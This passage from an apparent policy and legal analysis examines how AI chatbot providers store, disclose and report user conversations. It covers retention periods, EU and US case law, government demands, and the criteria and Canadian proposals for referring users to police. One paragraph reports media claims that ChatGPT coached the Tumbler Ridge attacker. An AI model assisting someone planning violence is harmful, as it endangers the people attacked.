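To choose how long to keep conversations, a provider can look back at the projects it found by linking stored ones. Suppose it found 40, and would have found 34 of them with 7 days of storage, 38 with 14 days and all 40 with 30 days. Keeping conversations for 30 days instead of 14 would then add 1.6 billion stored conversations and find two more projects. The provider may decide that two projects justify the extra storage, but it can't defend 30 days if it has never made this comparison. Some weapons projects could also last for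 months, in which case storing conversations longer for a few flagged accounts may find more projects than storing them longer for everyone.

Companies have shortened retention periods under pressure. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that Flock Safety, an American surveillance firm, cut its retention period to seven days in August 2026 after dozens of cases of police abuse.

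### What the EU data-retention cases require

The CJEU has treated storage as an interference in its own right since *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014). A 2006 directive made phone and internet companies record who contacted whom, when and from where, and keep the records for between six months and two years. The court held that keeping them interfered with privacy even if no official ever looked, and that official access was a further interference. It struck down the directive for several reasons:

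- It covered everyone, including people with no link to serious crime.
- It set no objective limits on which officials could see the data or for what purpose, and no court or independent body had to approve access.
- It applied one range of periods to all the data, however useful each kind was.
- It did not ensure that companies kept the data secure and destroyed it afterwards.

The day after the judgment, the Swedish phone company Tele2 announced that it would stop keeping the records. Swedish authorities ordered it to continue, and the dispute led to *Tele2 Sverige* (2016). The CJEU ruled that a state may not order general and indiscriminate retention to fight crime, even serious crime. A state may order targeted retention where objective evidence links the people or places to serious crime. As a rule, police may see only suspects' data and need prior approval from a court or independent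 body, except in urgent cases. They must also tell the people affected once doing so would no longer endanger the investigation.

The exception for national security in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) also requires independent review. The same judgment accepted orders that require a company to preserve data it already holds so that police can investigate a particular serious crime. A shorter retention period does not make a blanket rule lawful. In *SpaceNet* (2022), the court rejected a German law that required companies to keep location data for only four weeks and most other traffic data for ten weeks.

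These judgments bind states, so a government that ordered AI providers to store everyone's chats would conflict with them. Its legal position would be weaker than Sweden's, because chats are the content of communications, while the cases concern only data about communications. In *Schrems* (2015), the court said that giving authorities generalised access to the content of communications compromises the essence of the right to privacy. A law that gives such access therefore fails without any balancing.

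A company that chooses to store chats is instead subject to the GDPR, which forbids it to keep personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires. A regulator is still likely to ask the questions raised in the retention cases. A single retention period for all text, whether it concerns nerve agents or recipes, has the same fault as the period in the 2006 directive. The provider can reply that it has no power to prosecute and that users want their chat histories, but users' wishes justify keeping a history for them, not treating it as a safety archive.

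### Lawsuits and breaches

In May 2025 a judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times had sued the company over copyright, and the logs might show ChatGPT reproducing the newspaper's articles. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* reported that OpenAI had confirmed it was keeping deleted and temporary chats. Users who had deleted chats, relying on the promise that they would be erased within 30 days, had no part in the lawsuit. The duty to keep newly deleted chats lasted until late September. It did not cover business customers with zero retention, whose text OpenAI had never stored.

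The court then ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to give the newspaper's lawyers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed (Malkin, 2026, *When Conversations with AI Become Evidence*). The judge refused to reconsider the order in December. According to Christakis, the demand grew to 108 million conversations within three months. Removing names and account details helps protect privacy, but people often identify themselves in what they write.

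OpenAI has also faced the opposite complaint. In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish it for deleting chat logs, Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reported. The case was still awaiting a ruling on 2 November, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). A provider that deletes text on a fixed schedule, and wrote down its reasons before anyone sued, can defend itself against such a charge more easily than one that deletes irregularly. But it must suspend that schedule once a court orders it to preserve the text.

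Ordinary disputes can expose chats too. Christakis points out that one side in a divorce or an employment case can demand the other's conversations, and that no legal privilege protects the provider's records. In April, OpenAI (2026) published instructions for lawyers who want user data in civil cases. The company says it will notify users before disclosing their data where this is legally possible and appropriate.

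Security breaches can expose stored conversations without any legal process. In January 2025, security researchers at Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million log entries that included chat histories. Users can also expose their own chats through a feature they misunderstand. King and colleagues describe how OpenAI let search engines index conversations that users had shared, then removed the feature after a public backlash.

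A thief who copied the hypothetical provider's first-stage flags would get 73 million conversations, about a hundred times as many as the second-stage store holds. The theft of flagged conversations is also worse than the theft of ordinary chats, because each flag attaches a label such as "biological weapons" to a person's words, and nearly all of the labels are wrong.

### How governments ask for conversations

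A government demand is a warrant, order, subpoena or emergency request for data from a provider. The main American forms differ in who has to approve them.

| Demand | Who approves it | What it can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Usually a prosecutor, agency or grand jury | Account data, such as name, email address and payment details |
| Search warrant | A judge, on probable cause | Prompts, answers and uploaded files |
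| Emergency request | The provider, which may refuse | Data needed to prevent death or serious injury |
| Preservation request | Nobody outside the agency | Nothing yet, but the provider must keep a copy |
| National Security Letter | The FBI | Limited information about a user's identity |
| Order or directive under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act | A special court, which in one programme approves general rules instead of each target | Content and account data |

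Under its data request policy, OpenAI (2026) gives American authorities user content only in response to a warrant or its equivalent. Its Irish company, which contracts with users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, requires an order that a judge has authorised under Irish law. Foreign police generally have to go through their governments, though OpenAI may answer some of them directly.

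Emergency requests are the easiest to abuse because no judge reviews them. In 2021, Apple and Meta gave customer data to hackers posing as police, Bloomberg later reported. OpenAI requires the officer to explain the emergency, why there is no time for ordinary legal process, and how the data would avert the harm. Providers should also call the agency back on a number they already have on file.

Preservation requests get less attention, but they also affect how long conversations are kept. OpenAI will keep a copy of an account's data for 90 days, and for another 90 if asked, while the police seek a warrant. Christakis notes that this copy remains even if the user presses "delete". OpenAI says only that it may notify users of such requests, so they may find out late or never.

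OpenAI and Anthropic both promise to tell users about demands to disclose their data, unless the law forbids it or there is an emergency. OpenAI commits to telling them before it discloses anything, which gives them a chance to object in court.

OpenAI describes classifier outputs from its API, such as risk scores, as metadata derived from customer content. Under its policy, OpenAI releases non-content data in response to a subpoena, but the policy does not list risk scores as an example of such data or specify which rule applies to them. A score for violent intent reveals something about what the user wrote, so a provider should state that it will release scores only in response to a warrant.

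### Does the Constitution require a warrant?

For decades, Fourth Amendment protection for chatbot conversations would have depended on the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose that protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. The US Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to dialled phone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). Read literally, the doctrine would cover everything a person types into a chatbot.

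Courts began to limit the doctrine as people moved their private papers onto companies' servers. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), investigators obtained about 27,000 of a businessman's emails from his internet provider without a warrant. A federal appeals court held that this violated the Fourth Amendment, because an email provider is like a post office or phone company, which carries messages but isn't entitled to share them. The court still let prosecutors use the emails because the agents had relied on a statute in good faith.

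In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply the third-party doctrine to a week of records showing which cell towers a suspect's phone had used. Such records reveal a great deal about a person's life, and a phone creates them without its owner doing anything more than carrying it.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) went further. After a bank robbery in Virginia, police obtained a "geofence" warrant that required Google to search its location records for every phone within 150 metres of the bank during the hour around the robbery. Google first supplied data without names. After police narrowed the list twice, it identified three people, including Okello Chatrie. The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search, and that Chatrie had chosen to turn on the tracking service.

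On 29 June 2026 the court rejected both arguments. It ruled that Fourth Amendment protection does not depend on how much information the police take, and that people do not give up their privacy by using ordinary features of their phones. The court compared the location records to emails, documents and photographs, which "a user reasonably views as his own" even on Google's servers. Five justices joined the opinion, a sixth agreed only with the result, and three dissented. The dissenters warned of "seismic" implications, according to CyberScoop's *Supreme Court delivers ‘major win’ for tech privacy in Chatrie ruling* (2026).

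The ruling does not mention chatbots, but it makes a warrant requirement for chats much more likely. A year earlier, de Mello Barreto had thought the weakest point in the case for protecting chats was that people write them deliberately, whereas phones record location automatically. *Chatrie* weakens that distinction, because Google users had also switched on the location service. A chat is also more like a document than a location record is. Legal experts in Waldvogel and De Vynck's *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* say chat logs can be richer evidence than search logs, since they include the background a user gives and the exchange that follows.

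A prosecutor could reply that an email provider only carries a message to someone else, while a chatbot user writes to the company's own product. On this argument, the company is the intended recipient, and the law has long allowed recipients to repeat what they are told. I think most judges would resist this, because a user who wants an answer from software has not invited the company's staff to read the question. The Supreme Court has not settled the issue.

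### Everyone who typed certain words

A reverse-prompt warrant requires a provider to identify everyone who typed particular words, whereas an ordinary warrant starts with a suspect. Police have already used this method with search engines. After an arson attack killed five people in Denver in 2020, they had Google identify accounts that had searched for the house's address in the 15 days before the fire. In *People v. Seymour* (2023), Colorado's Supreme Court allowed the evidence because the police had acted in good faith, but it did not decide whether such warrants are valid in general.

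Forbes reported in October 2025 that federal investigators had used a warrant to ask OpenAI for the details of a user who had entered two particular prompts. An undercover agent knew the prompts because the suspect had shared them, so the warrant targeted one person. A request for the details of everyone who had asked about a certain poison could also include people who were not suspects.

Suppose 100 people a day ask the hypothetical provider about that poison, and police investigating a death want the names of everyone who asked in the month before. If the provider keeps conversations for 30 days, a warrant exposes 3,000 of them, nearly all from students, gardeners, worried parents and crime writers. If the provider keeps them for seven days, the warrant exposes 700. Stored risk scores would allow a broader search, because police could ask for every account whose score for violence passed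 some level. If the provider kept scores for seven years, police could get a list of suspects covering that whole period.

*Chatrie* does not decide whether reverse warrants are valid. The court sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether each step of the search had probable cause and was specific enough. EFF argues that bulk demands often fail these requirements and wants providers to promise to fight them in court. OpenAI's policy requires a request to identify accounts unambiguously, which a warrant for a common phrase cannot do. The company could object on that basis, but its policy does not bind a judge.

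Providers can protect conversations more firmly by changing how they store them. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it moved the location records these warrants sought to users' own devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. Chatbot providers could also keep saved chat histories on users' devices, or process conversations in systems whose contents they cannot read.

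### How many demands providers receive

The counts below come from the companies' own reports. Figures in brackets show how often the company disclosed data, where it says.

| Company and period | Account data | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
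| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 (7) | 2 (2) | 0 |

Government demands to OpenAI for content rose about elevenfold in 18 months, from 13 in its report for late 2024 to 146 in its *Trust & transparency*. They are still very rare for a service with hundreds of millions of users. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data from 84 accounts in response to content demands. The largest known disclosure came from the copyright order, which covered 20 million conversations, so an assessment of storage risks that considers only government demands would leave it out.

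OpenAI disclosed data for only one of ten emergency requests in that half-year. This suggests it checks such requests carefully, though some may have failed because it had no matching data.

National-security demands are harder to judge because American law lets companies publish only ranges for the number they receive. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 for the second half of 2025, and Anthropic reported between 0 and 99 for all of 2024. EFF asks companies to count bulk orders separately, but neither does, and a single reverse-prompt warrant could expose more people than all the other demands together.

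### A law modelled on bank records

De Mello Barreto proposes that legislators consider making AI providers keep records of dangerous use, as the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 makes banks keep records of customers and transactions. He argues that if companies only had to report misuse, they might be encouraged not to look for it. The Supreme Court upheld the bank law in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). He says it mattered that the government needed legal process to get the records, that the law covered specific kinds of transaction, and that the records had a clear link to law enforcement.

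His version would add safeguards to the limits on scanning and police use described earlier. Providers could not send the government unflagged conversations in bulk, and they would have to delete the data after a fixed period unless a warrant required them to keep it. Independent boards would watch for expansion of the system, and users could sue over improper access. The deletion rule would improve on present law, under which police can have an account's data preserved for months without a judge's approval.

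The comparison with banks is weakest on detection. A bank records a transaction that it carries out anyway and can easily check whether a cash payment exceeds $10,000, whereas a classifier has to infer what a person means. At the hypothetical provider's precision, nearly all the compulsory records would be about harmless people.

A statute requiring providers to scan would also create a constitutional problem. Unlike the reporting duty in *Rosenow*, it would probably make each provider a government agent and its scanning a warrantless search of every user. De Mello Barreto acknowledges that courts might demand stronger safeguards for chats than for bank records and might reject blanket monitoring. *Chatrie* has made both outcomes more likely.

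Bank reporting has also expanded because the $10,000 threshold, set in the early 1970s, was left unchanged for more than 50 years while inflation cut its real value to less than a seventh. In the 2023 fiscal year, banks and other firms filed about 20.8 million reports of large cash transactions and 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity. A legislator who copies the bank rules should give the reporting duty an expiry date, so that keeping it requires a new vote and new evidence.

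## Deciding when to report a user to the police

Reporting a user to the police needs its own proportionality test because it sends the conversation to a new recipient for a new purpose. A provider scans conversations to stop misuse of its service, while the police investigate people and can search their homes, arrest them and pass the conversation to a prosecutor. A mistaken report is also harder to undo than a mistaken account closure, because the provider cannot remove the conversation from police files.

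Referrals also differ from government demands. Police who seek a warrant already suspect someone, and a judge checks their reasons. When a provider refers a user, it creates the suspicion, and officers can arrive at the user's door before any judge has looked at the case.

### What American law permits

The main American rule is 18 U.S.C. § 2702, part of the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It generally forbids companies that carry or store the public's communications from disclosing what those communications contain. Under one exception, a company may give content to a government body if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The company may disclose only communications that relate to the emergency, and the exception does not require it to report anything.

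Christakis points out that this framework dates from email and messaging, and that chatbot conversations are more intimate and harder to interpret. It is also unclear whether the Act covers chatbots. The Act lets the intended recipient of a message agree to its disclosure, and a provider could claim to be the recipient of what users write to its chatbot. The Act also protects text that a company stores or processes for a customer, but only if the company has no authority to access it for other services, so conversations may fall outside that protection if the provider trains its models on them. Cheon and colleagues leave open whether the Act covers chatbots and use the emergency exception only as a benchmark.

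The answer affects how low a provider may set its threshold. If the Act applies, a provider that does not believe there is an emergency needs a different exception to report someone. One exception covers content that the company obtained inadvertently and that appears to concern a crime, but it is hard to describe text as inadvertently obtained when a classifier was built to find it. Another is consent, which a provider could argue users gave by accepting terms that mention reports to the police. If the Act does not apply, there is no such federal limit, and the company can largely choose its own threshold.

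The separate duty to report child sexual abuse material applies whether or not anyone is in immediate danger.

### The therapist's duty to protect

By contrast, American law can hold therapists liable for doing too little. In 1969 a student at the University of California told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her two months later. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. A later state statute limited the duty to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

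Cheon and colleagues discuss Lior's 2026 proposal, in *Tarasoff meets the AI age*, that AI companies could owe a narrow duty of this kind, which courts would apply case by case. Such a duty is attractive because the law would then protect the person in danger instead of leaving the decision to the company.

The comparison with therapists is weak in other ways. A therapist knows the patient and can ask another question or arrange an urgent appointment, while a reviewer at an AI company reads the transcript of a stranger who may be writing fiction. Liability would also encourage too many reports, because a victim's family can sue over a missed threat, while someone the police visited by mistake may never learn why.

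A court would also have to decide when the duty begins. If it began only once an employee had read a threat, a provider could reduce its liability by having employees review fewer conversations. If it began when a classifier flagged the conversation, the provider would have to act on every false positive.

In *Tarasoff*, the psychologist told the police, but nobody warned the victim, and she was killed. A provider should therefore ask who can prevent the harm, and when it contacts the police, it should tell them whatever it knows about the likely victim.

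### Five cases

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University, and a grand jury later indicted a student for murder. Christakis lists the attack among three episodes that show what is at stake in referral decisions. Its lessons for reporting thresholds depend on whether the provider had flagged the accused's conversations beforehand, which cannot be determined from the indictment. If it had not, the problem was that scanning missed them, and a lower threshold for reporting would have made no difference.

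The Tumbler Ridge case is clearer because OpenAI had found the account before the killings. In June 2025 its automated system flagged a user who had described scenarios of gun violence. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) reports that about a dozen employees then reviewed the posts. OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police. In February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself, so there will be no trial. After the police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account.

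The case became more serious for OpenAI in September, when media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the attacker (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*). If those reports are right, both the model's answers and the decision about reporting were failures, and a better rule for referring users to the police would fix only part of the problem.

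Christakis's third episode, an armed police call-out in Strasbourg, shows how severe the consequences of a report can be in a country far from the company's reviewers. The call-out does not show that the report was right, so an assessor also needs to know whether officers found a weapon or a plan, and what happened to the person afterwards.

A stalking case in Palm Beach County, Florida, is the best documented success. According to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026), OpenAI contacted the FBI after a user repeatedly described plans to harm an ex-girlfriend. The FBI told local police, who identified the woman and found that the user had been sending her anonymous messages. Officers arrested him in May 2026, and in August he pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. The case is much stronger than one that rests on the conversation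 alone, because the report led to evidence of conduct outside the chat.

In the most recent case, Anthropic reported a Florida woman in September 2026 for threats she allegedly typed to Claude. The case appears to rest largely on the conversation. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that she faces a second-degree felony charge, which in Florida carries up to 15 years in prison. The sheriff said she had admitted using Claude like a "diary". Cheon and colleagues, writing in October, could not confirm an indictment or a trial, and her arrest doesn't establish that she meant to attack anyone.

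These cases are a poor sample for judging referrals in general, because arrests and massacres reach the news and police visits that find nothing usually do not. OpenAI has not said how often it refers users to the police, so nobody outside the company can calculate what share of its referrals uncovered a real danger.

### How OpenAI loosened its threshold

OpenAI's rule, published in August 2025, allowed it to refer a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It had applied a similar standard to the Tumbler Ridge account two months earlier. After the shooting, Canadian ministers called the company to a meeting. Bloomberg Law's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that Evan Solomon, the AI minister, was disappointed that the company presented no substantial new safety measures.

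Two days after the meeting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Solomon that reviewers in June 2025 had not identified "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, with help from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for reviewers to find a risk of imminent violence. If OpenAI discovered the June 2025 account today, it would refer it to the police under the new criteria.

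O'Leary also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds at which automated systems flag violence. Detecting returning users matters because the attacker's second account shows how little a ban may achieve. The threshold checks could affect more people than the referral rule does, because a lower threshold means that staff read more private conversations, even if they report none of them.

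In its April 2026 safety notice, OpenAI kept the flexible criteria but committed to referring cases to the police when a user poses an imminent danger to others. Under the earlier rule, such referrals were optional.

OpenAI's threshold still includes the word "imminent", but it now excludes fewer cases. If a conversation doesn't reveal when or how someone will attack, reviewers have to infer the danger from the person's tone and behaviour over time. The referral then depends more on a prediction about the person and less on a plan they have described. Reporting such cases may be right, but OpenAI has not published how many more people it now reports as a result.

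A provider that loosens its threshold must also decide what to do about old cases. Osman (2026) reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that Solomon wanted OpenAI to reassess whether to refer each message it had flagged in the past year to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. Such a review might find another missed threat, but it would also mean rereading the messages of people whom reviewers had already cleared and judging them under a rule that did not exist when they wrote. A provider could reduce that intrusion by re-examining only the accounts it had closed for violence.

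### What Canada has proposed

Canada has not yet enacted a law on AI companies referring users to the police. In April its AI safety institute gained access to OpenAI's protocols, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). The government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June. As of 5 December the bill was still before a House of Commons committee, which will consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

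The bill would require large chatbots to act responsibly, under a new regulator. The most relevant AI provision is Section 51, according to an Epoch Times article republished by a group opposed to the bill. It would require a chatbot to interrupt a conversation immediately if the user expresses suicidal thoughts, an intention to self-harm, or an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone. The bill also deals with disclosure of companies' criteria for telling the police. GALA's *New Digital Safety Regime Raises the Bar for Social Media Platforms* says the regulator could issue guidance on when to contact the police.

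Lawyers and campaigners disagree about how much scanning the duty to interrupt conversations would involve. Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance*, a law firm's summary, finds no requirement to search proactively for harmful content. Epoch Times argues that a service cannot interrupt the right conversations without monitoring all of them. The critics are right that some program would have to assess every conversation, but the model could do this as it answers, without storing a flag or showing the text to staff. The duty therefore doesn't by itself justify human review or referral to the police. Penalties of up to 3% of global revenue could still lead companies to do more than the law requires.

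Other Canadian politicians want to go further. British Columbia's attorney general has asked for a Criminal Code change to ensure accountability for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge* (2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney promised in September that Parliament would address AI safety, but Karadeglija found it unclear whether he meant C-34 or a new bill.

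A law requiring referral would have to comply with the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. Department of Justice Canada's Charter statement, *Bill C-34* (2026), explains that a law authorising a search must intrude on privacy no more than reasonably necessary. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy doubts that mandatory reporting of flagged conversations can be easily reconciled with Charter protections. It also objects that reporting is a last resort, and that better design and risk assessment could prevent some cases from getting that far.

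Canada's privacy law already lets a business disclose personal information in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. A business that does so must tell the person whose information it disclosed, in writing and without delay. It can report a suspected offence under a different provision, which does not require notice.

### Eight criteria for a justified referral

Cheon and colleagues offer the most detailed test for referrals. They derived it by comparing AI conversations with confidential counselling, online posts and private messages, and drew mainly on American rules: the emergency exception in § 2702, federal health privacy rules and California's rules for therapists.

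Each criterion is required, presumptive or recommended. A referral that fails a required criterion is unjustified. A referral that fails a presumptive criterion can be justified only under a narrow exception that the company has published beforehand. Meeting a recommended criterion adds protection, but a referral can be justified without it. The table applies the criteria to what is publicly known about two of the cases.

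| Criterion | Strength | Tumbler Ridge account, June 2025 | Florida threats, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Serious harm to life or physical safety | Required | Scenarios of gun violence | Threat to attack with a gun |
| 2. Harm is about to occur | Presumptive | OpenAI found no imminent plan | No date reported |
| 3. Identifiable person, place or group at risk | Presumptive | None made public | A sheriff's office |
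| 4. A person decides from facts in the conversation, and the company has published which facts matter | Required | Staff reviewed it, but OpenAI had not published the facts | Staff reviewed it, but Anthropic had not published the facts |
| 5. The recipient suits the risk | Recommended | Police would have suited a risk to others | Police suited a risk to others |
| 6. The company sends only what is necessary | Required | No referral | Not public |
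| 7. The state separately controls punishment for the conversation itself | Recommended, for the state | No referral | The charge concerns the messages |
| 8. Users know the rules beforehand and learn of the referral afterwards | Required beforehand, recommended afterwards | OpenAI published its notice two months later | Anthropic had published the situations but not the procedure |

According to OpenAI, the Tumbler Ridge conversations met neither presumptive criterion. Cheon and colleagues propose an exception for conversations that concretely show means and preparations, if a person has confirmed that the user intends to attack and has a realistic possibility of doing so. Violent scenarios alone would not qualify, but a message about getting a gun for an attack could. A reviewer applying these criteria in June 2025 might therefore have made the same decision as OpenAI. The attack came eight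 months later, so the company was probably right that it was not imminent.

The Florida referral has a stronger basis. The user named a place and a weapon, and Anthropic's reviewers judged her threat credible. She gave no date, but that matters less if the rest of the conversation gave them reason to think she might act soon.

Strictly applied, however, that referral would still fail the test, as would every other referral by the six companies in the study, because none has published which facts decide a referral, as criterion 4 requires. This seems too strict. If someone describes a plan to kill a neighbour tonight, the company's failure to publish its rules is a fault it should correct, but it should not prevent the company from reporting the plan. Publication works better as a condition for running a referral programme than for making each report.

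The Florida case illustrates the problem that Criterion 7 addresses. Some laws on threats require that another person received the threat or could have seen it, and a user who treats a chatbot as a diary may not expect anyone to read it. A prosecutor could argue that the provider's staff were able to read the threat, but then the scanning would help create the offence. Cheon and colleagues suggest that a judge should review a referred conversation before the state uses it to punish the user for what it says. The ordinary rules would apply if the state used the conversation as evidence of another crime. In the Palm Beach case, the anonymous messages to the ex-girlfriend were separate conduct of this kind.

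### What the companies disclose

In the second part of their study, Cheon and colleagues checked the 27 public documents mentioned earlier, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, against the criteria that apply to companies. Four of the companies said they might report users to the authorities. The other two, Google and xAI, had only general provisions on sharing information, without naming the police as a recipient.

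OpenAI came closest to the criteria. It was the only company to limit referrals to imminent risks to people's physical safety, state that a person decides whether to refer a user, and exclude self-harm. Anthropic's privacy policy allows disclosure to prevent serious harm to people or property, and its consumer terms reserve a right to report users at its "sole discretion". Only Microsoft indicated that it limits how much it sends. No company required an identifiable target.

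OpenAI's good result depends on which of its documents defines the scope of referral. Its privacy policy also allows disclosure to governments to protect the company's rights and property. If that policy defines the scope, OpenAI has not narrowed it at all. The three evaluators originally read the documents that way, but changed their judgement after adopting a rule that a notice written specifically about referrals takes precedence over a general policy. The rule is reasonable, but OpenAI has not adopted it. The company could settle the matter by adding one sentence to its privacy policy.

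The three evaluators made 48 judgements, eight for each of the six companies. They all agreed on 40 in the first round. After the rule changed, they reconsidered seven, which brought the total they agreed on to 41, or 85%. They settled the rest by majority. They agreed for all six companies on imminence, targets, who decides, recipients and notice after a referral, but for only three on how far the company limits the information it sends.

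All three evaluators helped write the study and worked from the same guidelines, so their agreement shows that they applied the guidelines consistently, not that the guidelines are right. The percentages also don't correct for agreement by chance. The findings about what is missing are firmer because they hold under either reading of the documents. The study cannot show how the companies handle actual referrals.

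Companies could disclose more. OpenAI and Meta already explain which conversations can trigger alerts to families and friends, and who reviews those conversations. Five of the six companies also have a policy of telling users about government demands for their data, but none promises to tell users about referrals it makes itself.

### Should the danger have to be imminent?

Tumbler Ridge is the obvious argument for a lower reporting threshold. People who plan an attack months ahead may never tell a chatbot the date, and a rule that requires one will miss them. The police may also know things that a provider does not, such as earlier complaints or guns in the house. A conversation that looks ambiguous to a reviewer could give an officer information they lacked. Van Dort argues for a legal framework for reporting serious threats, which would at least mean the decision is no longer left to each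 company.

The argument against a lower threshold is that it mostly adds people who were never going to hurt anyone. Suppose a provider's reviewers confirm serious talk of violence in 2,000 accounts a year, and four of the owners will later attack someone. A rule that requires imminent danger and an identifiable target leads the provider to report 50 people, including two of the four attackers. A looser rule leads it to report 600, including three. The 550 extra reports identify one more attacker, whom the police may still be unable to stop, and bring 549 other people to police attention.

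These numbers are invented, but a provider can replace most of them with its own by testing both rules on the same past cases and asking the police what they found. The number of future attackers among people it never reported will remain uncertain.

A mistaken report can do serious harm. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, OpenAI defended its decision not to report the Tumbler Ridge account partly by warning that "over-enforcement" could hurt young people if police arrived unannounced. michaelgeist.ca (2026) argues that holding AI companies liable for failing to report private conversations creates its own risks, and favours more transparency over more reports. The surveillance studies discussed earlier also make it plausible that some users would stop confiding violent thoughts.

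A test that accepts evidence of preparation is better than one that always requires a date. A provider could refer a user who shows an intent to seriously hurt others if the conversation also reveals an imminent attack on an identifiable target or concrete steps towards an attack, such as buying a weapon or scouting a building. This is close to the exception that Cheon and colleagues propose. This test would catch some early plans without sending the police every violent fantasy, though it would still miss people who reveal neither a date nor any preparation. An American provider relying on § 2702 must also believe that the disclosure cannot wait, and a recent weapon purchase could support that belief.

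A provider needs a way to handle cases below the threshold for reporting to the police, because closing the account may only send the person elsewhere. In Geisel School of Medicine's *When Should AI Chatbots Call the Cops?* (2026), Nicholas Jacobson, who develops an AI therapy system at Dartmouth, favors more clinical oversight, so that companies manage risks instead of handing them to outsiders. A clinician could judge whether someone is venting or planning, and a trained person could contact the user. That would require more staff and a closer relationship with users than most chatbot companies now have, and some users would find a call from a company's clinician intrusive too.

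When a provider reports a user to the police, it should send the relevant excerpts and enough information to identify the person, and leave the police to seek the rest through legal process. Police seldom need a user's questions about a divorce or an illness to stop an attack. Once the danger has passed, the provider should tell the user about the report unless doing so would obstruct an investigation or put someone at risk.

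### Self-harm

A police report is often a bad way to help someone at risk of suicide. Suicide is not a crime in most jurisdictions, and fear of forced intervention can lead people to hide suicidal thoughts even from their doctors. Cheon and colleagues therefore recommend sending these cases to crisis support or emergency services instead of the police. They do not make this a required criterion, because American health privacy rules allow disclosure to the police.

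OpenAI stated in its August 2025 notice that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, and Cheon and colleagues found no later change to this practice. The other five companies' documents do not rule out such referrals. A provider that follows OpenAI's practice should say so plainly, because users in crisis may otherwise say nothing because they expect the police to come.

OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature, introduced in May 2026, offers an alternative to a police report. It lets an adult choose someone whom the company may alert if the user appears to be at serious risk. Trained staff review each case first, aiming to do so in under an hour, and the alert contains no chat details. For teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's, OpenAI may notify the parent in rare cases of acute distress. Both options reveal much less than a police report, but a parent or partner can be the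 cause of the distress, so reviewers need to read enough of the conversation to notice.

Canada's Bill C-34 would impose the same duty to interrupt a conversation whether a user expresses suicidal thoughts or threatens others. Interrupting is appropriate when someone asks for help with an attack. But someone who has just admitted to suicidal thoughts may experience it as rejection, unless the chatbot keeps talking with them until they reach a person who can help.

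Some conversations suggest a danger both to others and to the user, as when a man writes that he will kill his family and then himself. Cheon and colleagues would assess the two risks separately, send the police only the part about the family, and direct the man to crisis support. This makes sense for most of the conversation, but the provider should also tell the police that he is suicidal, because officers who don't know are more likely to handle the encounter badly.

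## Weighing the benefit against the harm

Balancing comes last because the earlier steps of the test remove harm that benefits nobody. The legal philosopher Robert Alexy illustrates this in *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality* with two cases from Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. In the first, the court struck down a rule that falconers had to pass a shooting test to get a licence. The rule was unsuitable because the test did nothing to ensure that they practised falconry properly. In the second, the court found a ban on Easter rabbits made of puffed rice, which shoppers might mistake for chocolate, unnecessary because a label would have protected shoppers just as well. Both rulings relieved people of a burden without making anyone else worse off. Balancing deals with cases where that is impossible, because more protection for the public means less privacy for users.

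The assessor should count as a benefit only what the programme achieves beyond the best alternative that is less intrusive. In an earlier example, that benefit was the two extra attempts in every 100 that storage and human review stopped.

An assessor can weigh the benefit against the harm by giving reasons, as a judge would, by estimating how large each is likely to be, or by using Alexy's formula.

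### A judge's reasoned comparison

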